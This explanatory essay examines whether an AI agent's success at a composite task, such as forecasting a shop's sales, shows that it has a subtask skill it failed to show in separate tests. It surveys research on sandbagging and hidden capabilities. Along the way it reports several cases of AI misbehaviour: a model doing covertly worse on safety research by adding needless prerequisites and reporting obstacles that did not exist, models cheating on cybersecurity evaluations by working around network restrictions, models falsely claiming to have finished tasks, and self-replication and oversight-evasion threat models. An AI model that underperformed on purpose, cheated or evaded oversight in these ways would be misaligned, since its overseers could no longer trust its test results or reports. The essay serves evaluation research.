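# Verifying that a composite AI task requires a given subtask skill

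## Composite tasks, component tests and the suspicion of a hidden skill

AI developers, government institutes and outside auditors test what AI systems can do. Some tests set a whole piece of work, such as repairing a program or analysing a dataset, and graders look only at the result. Other tests are short exercises in a single skill. When a system completes the whole piece of work but fails the exercises in a skill that the work seems to require, evaluators may suspect that it is hiding the skill. Whether the evidence supports that suspicion depends on whether the system could have done the work without the skill.

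In an invented case, an AI agent (a language model that can open files, run code and act over many steps) receives a folder of a shop's raw records, containing till receipts, price lists and a calendar of promotions. It must forecast sales for a December whose records the evaluators have held back. Its forecast comes within a few percent of the real figure. The evaluators then give the agent isolated exercises, each with a small, clean table of numbers. For each one, it must write code that fits a regression, an equation that predicts one quantity, such as sales, from others, such as price and day of the week. The agent fails nearly all of the exercises because its code crashes or returns the wrong equation.

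Forecasting sales from past records is a standard use of regression, so it is easy to conclude that the agent can fit regressions, did so for the shop, and is now pretending that it cannot.

But the agent could have made the forecast in other ways. It could have added up the previous December's receipts and carried the total forward, which gives a good forecast for a shop with steady trade. If the folder contains a dataset that teachers and bloggers have used for years, the model's training data may have included a published analysis of it, and the model may have recalled the answer. Or the agent's software might include a ready-made forecasting function, so the agent only had to pick the right column, pass it to the function and copy out the result. Such a function may well fit a regression internally, but the agent doesn't need to be able to write one. An agent that used any of these methods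 may fail the exercises because it cannot do them, not because it is hiding the skill.

### Wholes and parts

The forecasting job is a *composite task*, a task that evaluators see as involving several distinguishable subtasks. Here these might be reading the files, cleaning the records, fitting a model to them and reporting a number. A *subtask skill* is the ability to do one of those subtasks reliably across new instances, so a single correct or incorrect regression is not enough to show whether a solver has the skill. A *component test* tests one subtask skill in isolation, as the regression exercises do. The *solver* is the model, model with tools, or person attempting the task. Evaluators need to say which solver they mean, because a model with a forecasting function and the same model without one are different solvers and may differ in exactly the ability under dispute.

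Researchers already run component and composite tests side by side. *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026) tested agents on a real analysis pipeline, first one stage at a time and then from end to end, with three trials for each pairing of agent and task. The agents passed nearly all the single-stage trials in computing features and classifying behaviour. They did markedly worse when they had to run the whole pipeline, even on stages that most of them had handled well in isolation. To locate the failures, the researchers replaced the agents' intermediate results with correct ones at two points in the pipeline.

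AI agents commonly succeed at the parts of a task but fail the whole. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agents' failures, describes agents that make most of their individual tool calls correctly, or satisfy most of the constraints in a planning problem, and still frequently fail the task. Compounding errors explain some of this. If an agent gets each of a job's five necessary steps right 90 percent of the time, independently, it finishes the job only 59 percent of the time.

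The sales agent shows the reverse pattern. It forecasts well but almost never completes a regression exercise. By the same arithmetic, if forecasting required fitting a regression, the agent could not forecast correctly more often than it fitted the regression correctly. So either the exercises understate its ability to fit regressions, or the forecast did not need one. The exercises might understate its ability for ordinary reasons, such as an unfamiliar format or a limit of one attempt where the forecasting job allowed many, or because the agent failed on purpose.

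### Hidden capability, sandbagging and actual capability

A *hidden capability* is one that a system has but did not show in testing, for whatever reason. *Sandbagging* is narrower. In *AI Sandbagging*, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) define it as strategic underperformance on an evaluation. The strategy may come from a developer who wants a product to look harmless, or from the AI system itself. The researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then leading models, to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping up their scores on harmless ones. They also fine-tuned models (trained them further on a specialised dataset) to hide particular capabilities unless the prompt contained a password. The capabilities also stayed hidden on benchmarks not used in that training.

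A low score alone does not meet the definition of sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds, because a sandbagging model has the capability and strategically suppresses it in some contexts but not others. Models can also score below their ability for other reasons. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* mentions that a model trained to help with everything may still be averse to harmful tasks, and that a model may imitate how a person would respond when its own methods would work better.

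OpenAI came across a case of this less clear-cut sort in 2026, when its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra was quietly doing less on safety research. It added needless prerequisites, dropped solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. To check, the researchers built pairs of coding tasks. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news account of the company's report, the code in each pair was technically the same, and only the names, comments and documentation made it look like research on safety or on capabilities. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results from the report. Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items under the safety framing and about 16 percent under the other, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. The safety-framed score alone would therefore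 have underestimated Astra's ability. But calling the gap sandbagging would go further than the evidence, because OpenAI found no sign that the model was acting strategically. The company regards excessive caution as the simplest explanation, though it could not exclude motives that never appeared in the model's written reasoning.

A system underperforms, in the sense used here, when it scores below its *actual capability*, the best performance it can achieve on the task with the best elicitation techniques currently available. *Elicitation* means prompting, tooling or training meant to bring out a model's best performance, such as rewording a question, giving the model a place to run code, or fine-tuning it on worked examples. Evaluators can measure capability defined this way, but the result depends on the techniques available at the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes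 its capability results as a lower bound, because more prompting or fine-tuning, longer runs or different supporting software could bring out behaviour that the tests missed.

Fine-tuning raises a harder problem. Suppose the evaluators fine-tune the sales agent on worked regression exercises, and it then passes new ones. By the definition, fitting regressions was within its actual capability, but the definition leaves open whether the training revealed an existing skill or taught a new one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent capability may look the same as an absent one when evaluators compare only demonstrated behaviour, and that accuracy can rise with more data in both cases. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), training elicits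 a capability if it only makes already accessible behaviours more reliable, and creates one if it makes new behaviours accessible.

The amount of training a model needs to succeed is some evidence of whether it already had the skill, since a single example can hardly teach a complicated skill from nothing. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and a second team had to work out which. Training on a single correct demonstration of the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so the evidence is not conclusive. The second team classified one of the five models correctly before it was allowed to train them, and two afterwards. The organisers could use the password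 to establish which models were sandbagging, but nobody has such a password for the sales agent.

The difference between revealing a skill and teaching it matters more for some questions than for others. An evaluator worried about misuse may care mostly about how easily someone could get the skill out of the model, by whatever means. But the difference is decisive when the agent is accused of hiding its skill, because it cannot have hidden an ability it first acquired when the evaluators trained it.

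### Why evaluators compare the two results

Developers widely use the results of dangerous-capability tests to trigger their safety plans, as Taylor and colleagues note. For example, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The company's own rules then required safeguards even for internal use. A model that scores below its real level may therefore reach the public with fewer safeguards than it needs.

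That link between scores and consequences also gives a model a possible reason to fail. A model might lower its performance to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces, according to Anthropic's 2026 risk report, as summarised in Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. *Propensities Please* (2026) builds an experiment around this motive, using data-analysis questions. The model learns that it has answered ten questions correctly so far, and that any model with more than ten correct answers will undergo a procedure to remove its capability for sabotage. Its instructions also tell it to underperform covertly on such tests. A model that then fails has shown that it can sandbag when given the goal and the method, but not that it would do so on its own initiative.

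There is less evidence that models sandbag spontaneously. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found models able to sandbag when prompted but had no evidence that they had tried to do so spontaneously. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) cites earlier research in which some models schemed spontaneously, including by strategically underperforming. The absence of confirmed cases in ordinary testing is only modestly reassuring, because OpenAI expects that it could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

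Methods for recognising deliberate failure from answers alone remain underdeveloped. One method, from clinical neuropsychology, uses forced-choice questions to identify patients who feign an impairment. A person who doesn't know the answers scores at about chance, so a person who scores far below chance must know many of the right answers and be avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* tried this on small language models instructed to underperform, but the models favoured particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. The method also offers little help with the sales agent, because a coding exercise has no useful chance level to fall below.

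Comparing a model's performance on a composite task with its performance on the component tasks looks attractive because it requires no access to the model's internals and no further training. It also fits the general expectation that language models tend to do better on easy problems than on hard ones. Redwood Research cites this tendency when it treats an unsuspicious capability profile as evidence against sandbagging. An agent that produces a sound forecast from a messy folder but cannot fit a line to a clean table has an odd-looking profile.

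However, it looks odd only if we assume that the agent did the forecast the hard way. AISI put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five attempted to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Some models looked up answers online, some worked around network restrictions, and some just guessed. An agent can also avoid the difficult part of a job without breaking any rules, for example by carrying forward last year's sales as many shopkeepers do.

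### The dependency claim

The suspicion about the sales agent therefore rests on an assumption that evaluators can easily leave unstated. This assumption, the *dependency claim*, is that a particular solver in a particular setting could not have completed the composite task without the subtask skill. In the example, the claim is that the agent, with the records and tools it had, could not have forecast the shop's sales correctly unless it could fit a regression in code.

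If the forecast requires regression, getting it right is strong evidence that the agent has that skill, and its failure in the exercises needs explaining. Sandbagging is one possible explanation among several. If the agent could have made the forecast without regression, we may learn very little from the forecast about its skill at regression, and the failed exercises may accurately measure what it can do.

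The claim has to specify the solver and setting because it can hold in one arrangement and fail in another. Evaluators make it more plausible when they remove the previous December's receipts, use the private records of a shop that nobody has written about and take away the forecasting function, but they may have overlooked some other way to a good forecast. "Could not" still needs a more careful definition. Even in this loose form, the claim is easier to doubt than to establish. A sceptic can cast doubt on it by describing one workable way to forecast the sales without a regression, even without showing that the agent used it, while an evaluator who wants to rely on the claim has to rule out every such way that was open to the agent, including those nobody has thought of yet.

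## What it means for a task to require a skill

An agent that can't forecast may still guess the right number. Suppose the shop took £50,000 in December and the graders accept any forecast within 5 percent, from £47,500 to £52,500. An agent that picks a figure at random between £40,000 and £60,000 passes a quarter of the time. If "could not have completed the task" meant that success without the skill was impossible, almost no task would count as requiring a skill, so evaluators have to state the claim in terms of how likely an agent without the skill is to succeed.

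In its exact form, the dependency claim names a class of solvers, the tools and materials they have, their budget and the pass mark. It holds if every solver in the class that lacks the skill has at most a small chance, ε, of completing the composite task on those terms:

P(pass | the solver lacks the skill, on the stated terms) ≤ ε

The probability on the left is the *bypass rate*, q. Evaluators choose ε, preferably before they see any results, and it should be smaller for more serious conclusions. The condition must hold for every solver, because an average over ten solvers can look low even if one of them nearly always succeeds.

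### How the terms change the answer

In a version of the sales task that favours the claim, the solvers are language models that cannot fit a regression in code. They get the shop's records without the previous December's receipts, and they can write programs but have no forecasting function. They may submit only one forecast, which must fall within 2 percent of the true figure. Under these conditions q is probably low, but changing any one of them can raise it a great deal.

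Tools clearly affect whether a task requires a skill, since an agent with a forecasting function no longer needs to write a regression. The effect of the budget is easier to overlook. If the agent may submit several forecasts and learns each time whether it was too high or too low, it can keep halving the range. Starting from a range of £40,000 to £60,000, it is certain to get within 2 percent of the true figure by the fifth submission without analysing any records.

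Repeated attempts help even without such feedback, if graders count only the best one. The random guesser who passes a quarter of the time at the 5 percent mark will pass at least once in ten independent tries about 94 percent of the time. Testers often score this way. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes cybersecurity tests in which the model made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and one success counted as solving it. This rule is sensible for finding out whether a model can ever do something, but a dependency claim that holds for a single run may fail for the test as scored. A bypass that works in only one run out of fifty would succeed at least once in 200 independent attempts about 98 percent of the time.

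Whether the dependency claim is true and useful depends partly on the pass mark. If the graders accept any answer within 20 percent, the agent can pass without using regression by taking an average autumn month and adding a rough allowance for Christmas. If they require accuracy within 0.1 percent, even agents that are excellent at regression will fail. The claim is then true but useless, since q is close to zero only because everyone fails. Evaluators therefore also need to know that solvers with the skill sometimes succeed.

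Finally, a task can require a skill for one class of solvers but not for another. The shop's owner may know nothing about regression and still forecast December to within 2 percent, using twenty years of experience running the shop. A model that cannot write a regression might instead average the past weeks that most resemble the coming ones.

### Routes and required steps

Evaluators can make these alternatives visible by drawing the composite as a graph. An AND node stands for steps that the solver must all complete, and an OR node for alternatives of which one is enough. The sales task, with the December receipts and the forecasting function both available, might look like this:

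```
Forecast December sales (AND)
|-- read the files
|-- get an estimate (OR)
|     |-- clean the records AND fit a regression in code
|     |-- add up last December's receipts AND adjust for growth
|     |-- clean the records AND call the forecasting function
|-- report the number
```

A route is a set of steps sufficient to complete the task. This graph has three routes, one for each way of getting an estimate. A route is feasible if the solver has a real chance of completing it on the stated terms. The task requires a step only if every feasible route includes it, so evaluators can find the required steps by listing the feasible routes and keeping the steps they share.

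| What the evaluators remove | Routes still open | Steps on every open route |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Regression, last December, function | Read, report |
| The forecasting function | Regression, last December | Read, report |
| Last December's receipts | Regression, function | Read, clean, report |
| Both | Regression | Read, clean, fit a regression, report |

Removing only the forecasting function does not support the dependency claim, and removing only the receipts makes cleaning the only required step. Regression becomes required only if both are removed and the graph is complete. The list of required steps can grow only when a route is closed and shrink only when a new route is discovered.

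The graph simplifies by treating each route as open or closed, when the solver has some probability of completing it. Ten independent routes that bypass the skill, each with a 1 percent chance of working, may all look too unlikely to draw, but a solver that can try them all has nearly a 10 percent chance of completing at least one. Evaluators who cross out unlikely routes one at a time can end up with a bypass rate well above the ε they chose.

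### Need, use and sufficiency

Saying that a task "needs" a skill can mean that every solver needs it, that this solver needs it, that this solver used it, or that having it is enough. The differences show up when an agent has a working backup. Suppose the sales agent writes a correct regression and submits its forecast, but the folder also contains the previous December's receipts. If the code had crashed, the agent would have added up the receipts and passed anyway.

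| Claim | True in this case? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Every solver needs regression | No | This agent is a counterexample |
| This agent needs regression | No | It would have passed by using the receipts |
| This agent used regression in this run | Yes | The submitted forecast came from its regression |
| Regression is sufficient for the task | No | An agent that could not read the files would still fail |

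An evaluator who wants to know whether the agent can fit regressions doesn't need the dependency claim here. The agent wrote a working regression, so it could do so at least once, even if it might have solved the task another way. The dependency claim matters when nobody can tell from the record of the run how the agent reached its answer.

In an example of the opposite case, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the cybersecurity tests mentioned above, but it solved two of them by an unintended shortcut, so those two did not require the intended method. Google's experts read the transcripts and judged that the model could probably have solved both as intended, partly because the shortcuts made them only slightly easier. Google counted both as solved. That was the cautious choice for a company deciding whether a model is dangerous, but it rests on the experts' judgement,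 because completing the challenges did not show that the model could use the intended method.

A skill can be required for a task without being enough to complete it. Google gives its models multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry, and describes the knowledge they test as "necessary, but not sufficient" to help someone cause harm. A low score is therefore mildly reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether the model could help with the rest of the work.

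All four claims also depend on how evaluators define the skill. If the skill is "quantitative reasoning", every way of producing a sales forecast requires it, including adding up receipts, so the dependency claim is trivially true. If it is "fitting a regression with one particular Python library", the claim is false, because other libraries can fit the same regression. Neither definition helps explain why the agent failed the exercises.

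The worst mistake is to define the skill broadly for the composite task and narrowly for the component test. If the forecast requires quantitative reasoning and the agent failed to write regressions, it does not follow that the agent is hiding anything. It may reason well about quantities but write bad regression code. The dependency claim has to refer to the same skill that the component test measures, and evaluators should decide in advance how to classify borderline cases. For example, an agent might try thousands of possible price effects and keep the one that best matches past sales. Some evaluators would call this fitting a regression by brute force and others would call it a way around regression, so q depends on whose definition is used.

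### RepliBench and its stated condition

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* applies this kind of analysis to a dangerous composite task. It is a set of tests for autonomous replication, the ability of an AI system to create copies of itself that can spread across the internet. *RepliBench* adapts fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an unwanted event, such as a reactor losing its cooling, and works backwards through AND and OR nodes to the component failures that could cause it. It puts successful replication at the top of the tree and works back to the capabilities an agent would need.

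The designers identified four capabilities the agent needs. It must obtain its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It must install and run copies of itself on new machines. It must acquire the money or computing power to keep those copies running. Finally, it must persist, which means keeping its access to the machines and staying out of human control for long periods. The designers divided each capability further into parts they could test, which gave 20 families of tasks and 86 individual tasks.

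*RepliBench* tests only these components, not the whole process of replication. The AI Security Institute therefore makes its conclusion conditional on its breakdown of replication into capabilities, which it calls "the model we are considering". Under that breakdown, a system that cannot perform all the tasks likely cannot replicate by itself. The Institute also says that a system that passed every component test might still fail to replicate from end to end.

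This inference runs in the opposite direction from the one about the sales agent, but it relies on the same premise. If replication requires persistence, an agent that lacks persistence cannot replicate, and an agent that has replicated must have had persistence. Anyone who accepts *RepliBench* as evidence that a model cannot replicate should also accept that a model that did replicate had all four capabilities, whatever it scored on the component tests.

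The condition excludes some routes to replication. For example, a person who rents computers for the agent removes its need to acquire resources, and *RepliBench* allows in its abstract that replication could emerge with human assistance. This does not contradict the breakdown, because an agent with a human helper is a different solver, but anyone who quotes the four requirements without the condition will miss this exception. Lower in the tree, the tasks under "obtaining resources" test different ways of getting money or computing power, so an agent that fails one may still obtain them another way. Failure on a single task is strong evidence of inability only where the tree has no alternative to that task.

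Whether a model has the skills that replication requires also depends on how hard a version of each skill is needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model in the original 2025 tests, though newer models are far stronger. It had a better than even chance of at least one success in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only 9 families when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

Some failures may also have had causes other than inability. The AI Security Institute saw models claim to have finished tasks without taking any action, refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. An evaluator who took such a failure as evidence of a missing skill would wrongly conclude that the model could not replicate, even if the breakdown into four capabilities were perfect.

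Developers do not always state such conditions. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), a rogue AI copying its own weights out of a company "requires models that can manipulate humans and hack systems". The sentence is meant to illustrate a kind of risk rather than report a finding, but it does not specify the security arrangements the AI would face. If an employee had left the weights in a folder the AI could read, on a machine with an open internet connection, the AI might not need to manipulate anyone or hack anything.

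### Whether severe harm requires stealth and situational awareness

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses route analysis. It sets "critical capability levels" by studying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and identifying the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause it. When there are several paths, "minimal set" could mean the capabilities they all share or those the easiest one demands. In the full sales graph, every route involves reading and reporting, and the easiest also involves adding up receipts. A model that lacks either shared skill can't take any route, but one that lacks only the ability to add up receipts might still take a harder route. Under either interpretation, the analysis covers the main foreseeable paths, whereas a skill is required only if every feasible path needs it.

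Google DeepMind made its most explicit dependency claim in a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. They argued that a misaligned AI, one with such goals, would need both stealth (the ability to get around oversight) at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness (the ability to discover and use relevant facts about its own deployment). They then argued from test results that the model lacked at least one of these capabilities, which is enough to prevent severe harm from scheming if such harm requires both.

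*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield et al., 2026) examines this argument. Six reviewers spent about four person-months on it, with limited contact with the company. They praised its openness but found little support for the premise that severe harm requires both capabilities. DeepMind had justified the stealth requirement by arguing that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those employees. The reviewers found no worked examples or formal threat analysis to support this, although the safety case's diagram cited "threat modelling and examples".

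The reviewers offered two counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers cited an estimate of $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Neither disaster involved covert skill. In the reviewers' account, access to a privileged channel and the failure of ordinary controls mattered instead.

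Knight Capital is the weaker example by the reviewers' standard. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers adopted a threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, over 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Knight lost less than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's update meets the threshold.

Both were accidents, though, and the premise concerns an AI that intends harm. The accidents do refute the safety case's claim that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", because CrowdStrike's staff caused it unintentionally. They are much weaker evidence about sabotage. Software companies release enormous numbers of changes, almost all harmless, so an occasional disaster is compatible with a tiny chance of disaster per change. A saboteur has to find a change that will do great damage and also pass review, and the CrowdStrike outage does not show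 how hard that is.

However, a saboteur who chooses carefully should do better than an engineer who blunders, and a deliberate flaw that looks like an honest mistake will go through the same review as a real one. Disguising it takes some stealth, but not obviously as much as the most skilled humans have. An AI agent may also get far more chances than any employee, which matters for the same reason as the 200 attempts in the cybersecurity tests. So the accidents don't rule out a need for *some* stealth, but they make the "top human-level" requirement doubtful.

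Deliberate wrongdoing by an insider would be a closer comparison. The reviewers briefly mention Société Générale, the French bank that lost about €4.9 billion in 2008 on a trader's unauthorised positions, as another case without top human-level covert behaviour. The trader hid what he was doing, so the case supports requiring stealth. But he was fairly junior, and if his level of concealment was enough, DeepMind required too much stealth.

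Phuong and colleagues can reasonably reply that their claim is limited in scope. In Google's later description of their work, the two requirements apply to three threats that the company expects to be important: sabotage of code, research and decisions. To sabotage any of these over time, an AI must usually avoid being noticed, and it can hardly plan that without knowing something about its overseers. The premise also assumes oversight about as strong as that for employees, so an AI that causes harm where nobody is watching is not a counterexample.

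The researchers listed several ways their argument could fail. A model might have some other superhuman ability, such as writing code that reviewers cannot understand, or might act too fast for reviewers to oversee. Reviewers might check AI-written code less carefully than human work because there is so much of it, and a company might weaken its oversight to save money. They still expected the safety case to hold for the near future.

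The strength of the reply depends on which claim it is meant to support. Scheming is covert by definition, so the claim that harm through scheming requires some stealth and some awareness of being overseen is close to trivial. But the safety case's headline claim is that the AI "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which doesn't mention scheming. Barrett and colleagues understood this wording to be deliberate, on the assumption that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. On that reading, the claim is far from trivial, and accidents count against it. In one of the reviewers' own scenarios, a coding assistant with excessive permissions gets human approval for a change to a cloud service's settings that later causes a huge outage. The only capability the reviewers list as necessary is writing and modifying code, though stealth and situational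 awareness would help.

The evidence for the situational awareness requirement has a similar gap. DeepMind cited one work by Cotra and one by Ngo and colleagues. The reviewers accept that Cotra's report supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some situational awareness, but the report does not establish how much. Ngo and colleagues also describe failures that require no situational awareness, such as reward hacking, where a system exploits flaws in how it is scored during training.

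A further objection is that DeepMind tested mainly the model, while a deployed system also includes instructions, stored memory, tools and permissions. The instructions may contain facts about the deployment that the model could not have discovered itself, and the software that runs the agent may split a harmful project into steps that each look innocent to a monitor. Either would supply part of the capability that the model lacks, much as the forecasting function does for the sales agent. So even if severe harm requires knowledge of the deployment and a way past the monitors, the *model* might not need to score well on tests of situational awareness and stealth.

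The reviewers recommend that DeepMind show that the model lacks both capabilities, not just that it lacks at least one. The argument would then hold even if severe harm required only one of them. It would still not cover a route to severe harm that requires neither, like the coding assistant's outage.

In 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 situational awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, and Google concluded that it fell short of the relevant threshold. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google wrote in October 2026 that it could not rule out that the newer Gemini 4 Argon, without safeguards, was approaching its current threshold for the two capabilities. That threshold requires only enough stealth to get around basic oversight. Phuong and colleagues thought severe harm would take more, so Argon may still lack the stealth in their premise. If a later model has both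 capabilities, the premise can no longer be used to argue that the model is incapable of severe harm. It also won't show that the model could cause such harm, because Phuong and colleagues argued only that the two capabilities were necessary.

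## The inference to hidden capability, premise by premise

Written out in full, the case against the sales agent has six steps:

1. The agent completed the composite task.
2. Completing it requires the subtask skill.
3. So the agent has the skill.
4. The agent failed the component test of that skill.
5. So it has a capability that it did not show.
6. So it concealed the capability.

Evaluators observe the completed task and the failed test (steps 1 and 4). Step 2 is the dependency claim, and they infer the rest.

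Both observations must be of the same solver, and evaluators cannot assume this when they access a model over the internet. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from hosted models twice. One model's answers differed from those it had given two months earlier on 33.6 percent of the questions in a truthfulness test, where the researchers expected about 2 percent. Something about the system served under that name had changed, so if an agent forecasts well in June and fails the exercises in August, it may be a different model by then.

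A skill has to be reliable, so step 3 requires more than one good forecast, even if the dependency claim is true. Step 4 requires a component test of the same skill, with enough exercises that a capable agent would rarely fail by chance.

If all of this holds, step 5 follows directly. Step 6 adds a claim about why the failure happened. Van der Weij and colleagues define sandbagging as strategic, so the failure counts as sandbagging only if it served some purpose of the agent or its developer.

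### How the bypass rate changes the odds

The dependency claim holds only to a degree, so the conclusion is also a matter of degree. Suppose that before any testing, evaluators think the agent is as likely to have the skill as to lack it. An agent with the skill completes the composite 80 percent of the time, and an agent without it does so with probability q, the bypass rate. An agent with the skill fails the component test 10 percent of the time, whether honestly or on purpose, and an agent without it fails 95 percent of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the odds that an agent with these two results has the skill:

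odds = (0.8 / q) × (0.10 / 0.95)

The fraction on the left comes from the completed composite and grows as the bypass rate falls. The fraction on the right comes from the failed exercises and divides the odds by 9.5. The failures are good evidence that the agent cannot fit regressions, but anyone who already suspects concealment can easily overlook this because they see the failures as a puzzle to explain.

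| Bypass rate q | Probability of the skill after the composite alone | After the failed component test as well | Probability of concealment, if half of the 10 percent is ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 89% | 45% |
| 0.1 | 89% | 46% | 23% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 17% | 9% |

With these numbers, the agent probably has the skill only if q is below about 0.08. Evaluators can estimate q by running solvers known to lack the skill, but they need more than a rough guess, because the conclusion reverses if q is 10 percent rather than 1 percent. The result also depends on the starting odds. If evaluators had initially thought that only one such agent in ten could fit regressions, the 89 percent would fall to 48 percent.

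The last column gives the probability that the agent is concealing the skill, which is lower than the probability that it has the skill because some skilled agents fail the exercises for ordinary reasons. If those agents make up half of the skilled agents that fail, the probability of concealment is half the probability of the skill, or 45 percent in the most favourable row. Even if the bypass rate were exactly zero, which would make the skill certain, the probability of concealment would be only 50 percent.

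Multiplying the two fractions assumes that the results are independent given the skill, meaning that once we know whether the agent can fit regressions, knowing its result on the composite doesn't help us predict its result on the exercises. This can easily be false, because an agent that hides the skill in the exercises might also hide it in the forecasting job. Suppose that every concealer fails both tests while the overall rates stay the same. A completed composite then rules out concealment, and at q = 0.01 the probability of the skill drops from 89 to 82 percent. The simple product can also understate the probability of the skill. Suppose a forecasting function lets an unskilled agent complete the composite and would have got it through the exercises too. Failing the exercises is then evidence against that explanation, which the simple product doesn't take into account.

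### Ten composites with one bypass

Evaluators might hope to compensate for a high bypass rate by setting more composite tasks. If the bypass rate q is 0.1 and the results are independent, an agent without the skill has a one in ten billion chance of completing all of ten tasks.

But suppose the ten composites are the folders of ten shops, and each contains the previous December's receipts. An agent that thinks of adding up the receipts for one shop will do it for all of them. If the bypass rate is 10 percent because one unskilled agent in ten thinks of this, then one unskilled agent in ten completes all ten composites. Ten successes therefore raise the odds that the agent has the skill by a factor of at most 8, the same as one success, and after the failed exercises the probability that it has the skill is still no higher than 46 percent.

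Taylor and colleagues found an extreme case in the UK AI Security Institute's auditing game. One of their tests was tic-tac-toe against a program that always makes the same replies, so a model can succeed in every game by repeating one sequence of moves. A hundred such successes show that the model knows the sequence, but they are hardly better evidence that it can play tic-tac-toe than a single success would be.

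Tests with different names and questions can also overlap. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that three underlying factors explained 77 percent of the variation between models. The models' estimated abilities on two of the benchmarks, both made up of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. A high correlation doesn't prove that two tests share a bypass, but it is a reason not to count them as two independent results. A new composite adds the most evidence when it closes the bypass that the earlier ones left open, for instance by using a shop that opened in January and has no previous December.

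### From an unshown skill to a concealed one

Even if the agent can fit regressions, it may fail the exercises because of how evaluators present them. *Playing Dumb*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes biosecurity questions each written in two versions, one that looks like an exam question and one that looks like a casual user's question. When leading models were instructed to sandbag, their accuracy differed by more than 50 percent between the two versions. A gap of that size would be strong evidence of sandbagging if the same models showed little or no gap without the instructions.

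Evaluators need that comparison because small changes in wording also change the answers of models that have no incentive to hide a capability. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put an irrelevant sentence before each question, such as a remark about tourists at a castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sampled each model's answers repeatedly with and without the added sentence. Across 26 models and six benchmarks, answers that shifted more were more likely to be wrong.

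Missing context can have a similar effect. In the forecasting job, the agent could open the price list and the promotions calendar to check what a column meant. The exercises give it only a table, so it is less likely to notice that it has predicted prices from sales instead of sales from prices. Evaluators can add the context and see whether the score recovers, but they could not infer from a recovery why it had been low. Taylor and colleagues tried a range of prompts, including some irrelevant to the task, and many raised the scores of honest models at least as much as those of sandbagging models.

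A model may also refuse a task. Regression exercises are unlikely to provoke this, but evaluators worry most about hidden skills in fields such as hacking and biology, where models are trained to decline some requests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude models often openly refused safety research tasks. Evaluators can set open refusals aside because they aren't concealment, but a half-hearted attempt, or soft refusal, is harder to classify. The research update *White Box Control at UK AISI* describes the Institute's review of real test runs, which found some soft refusals and some signs that models had recognised the test, but no sandbagging.

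The remaining explanation is chance. An agent that gets 90 percent of regressions right will miss at least one of three exercises 27 percent of the time, so a test that requires all three fails many capable agents. Models also vary between runs. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues turned off the usual random sampling of words and repeated the test, the typical hosted model still got different scores on 2.8 percent of the items in one benchmark and 25 percent in another. Chance can't explain why the sales agent failed nearly all of its exercises if they were independent, but a single fault common to all of them, such as a missing code library, could.

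*Propensities Please* contains a test designed to exclude most of these explanations. The model answers each question both in plain form and under a note saying that it is part of a dangerous-capability evaluation. The model was previously taught that versions which went through this evaluation got only about a third of their questions right afterwards and were retired within a month. The researchers count only questions the model answered correctly in plain form, so its ability and most of the wording stay the same while the stakes change. They call a wrong answer sandbagging only if another model reads the full transcript, including the reasoning, and finds the error deliberate.

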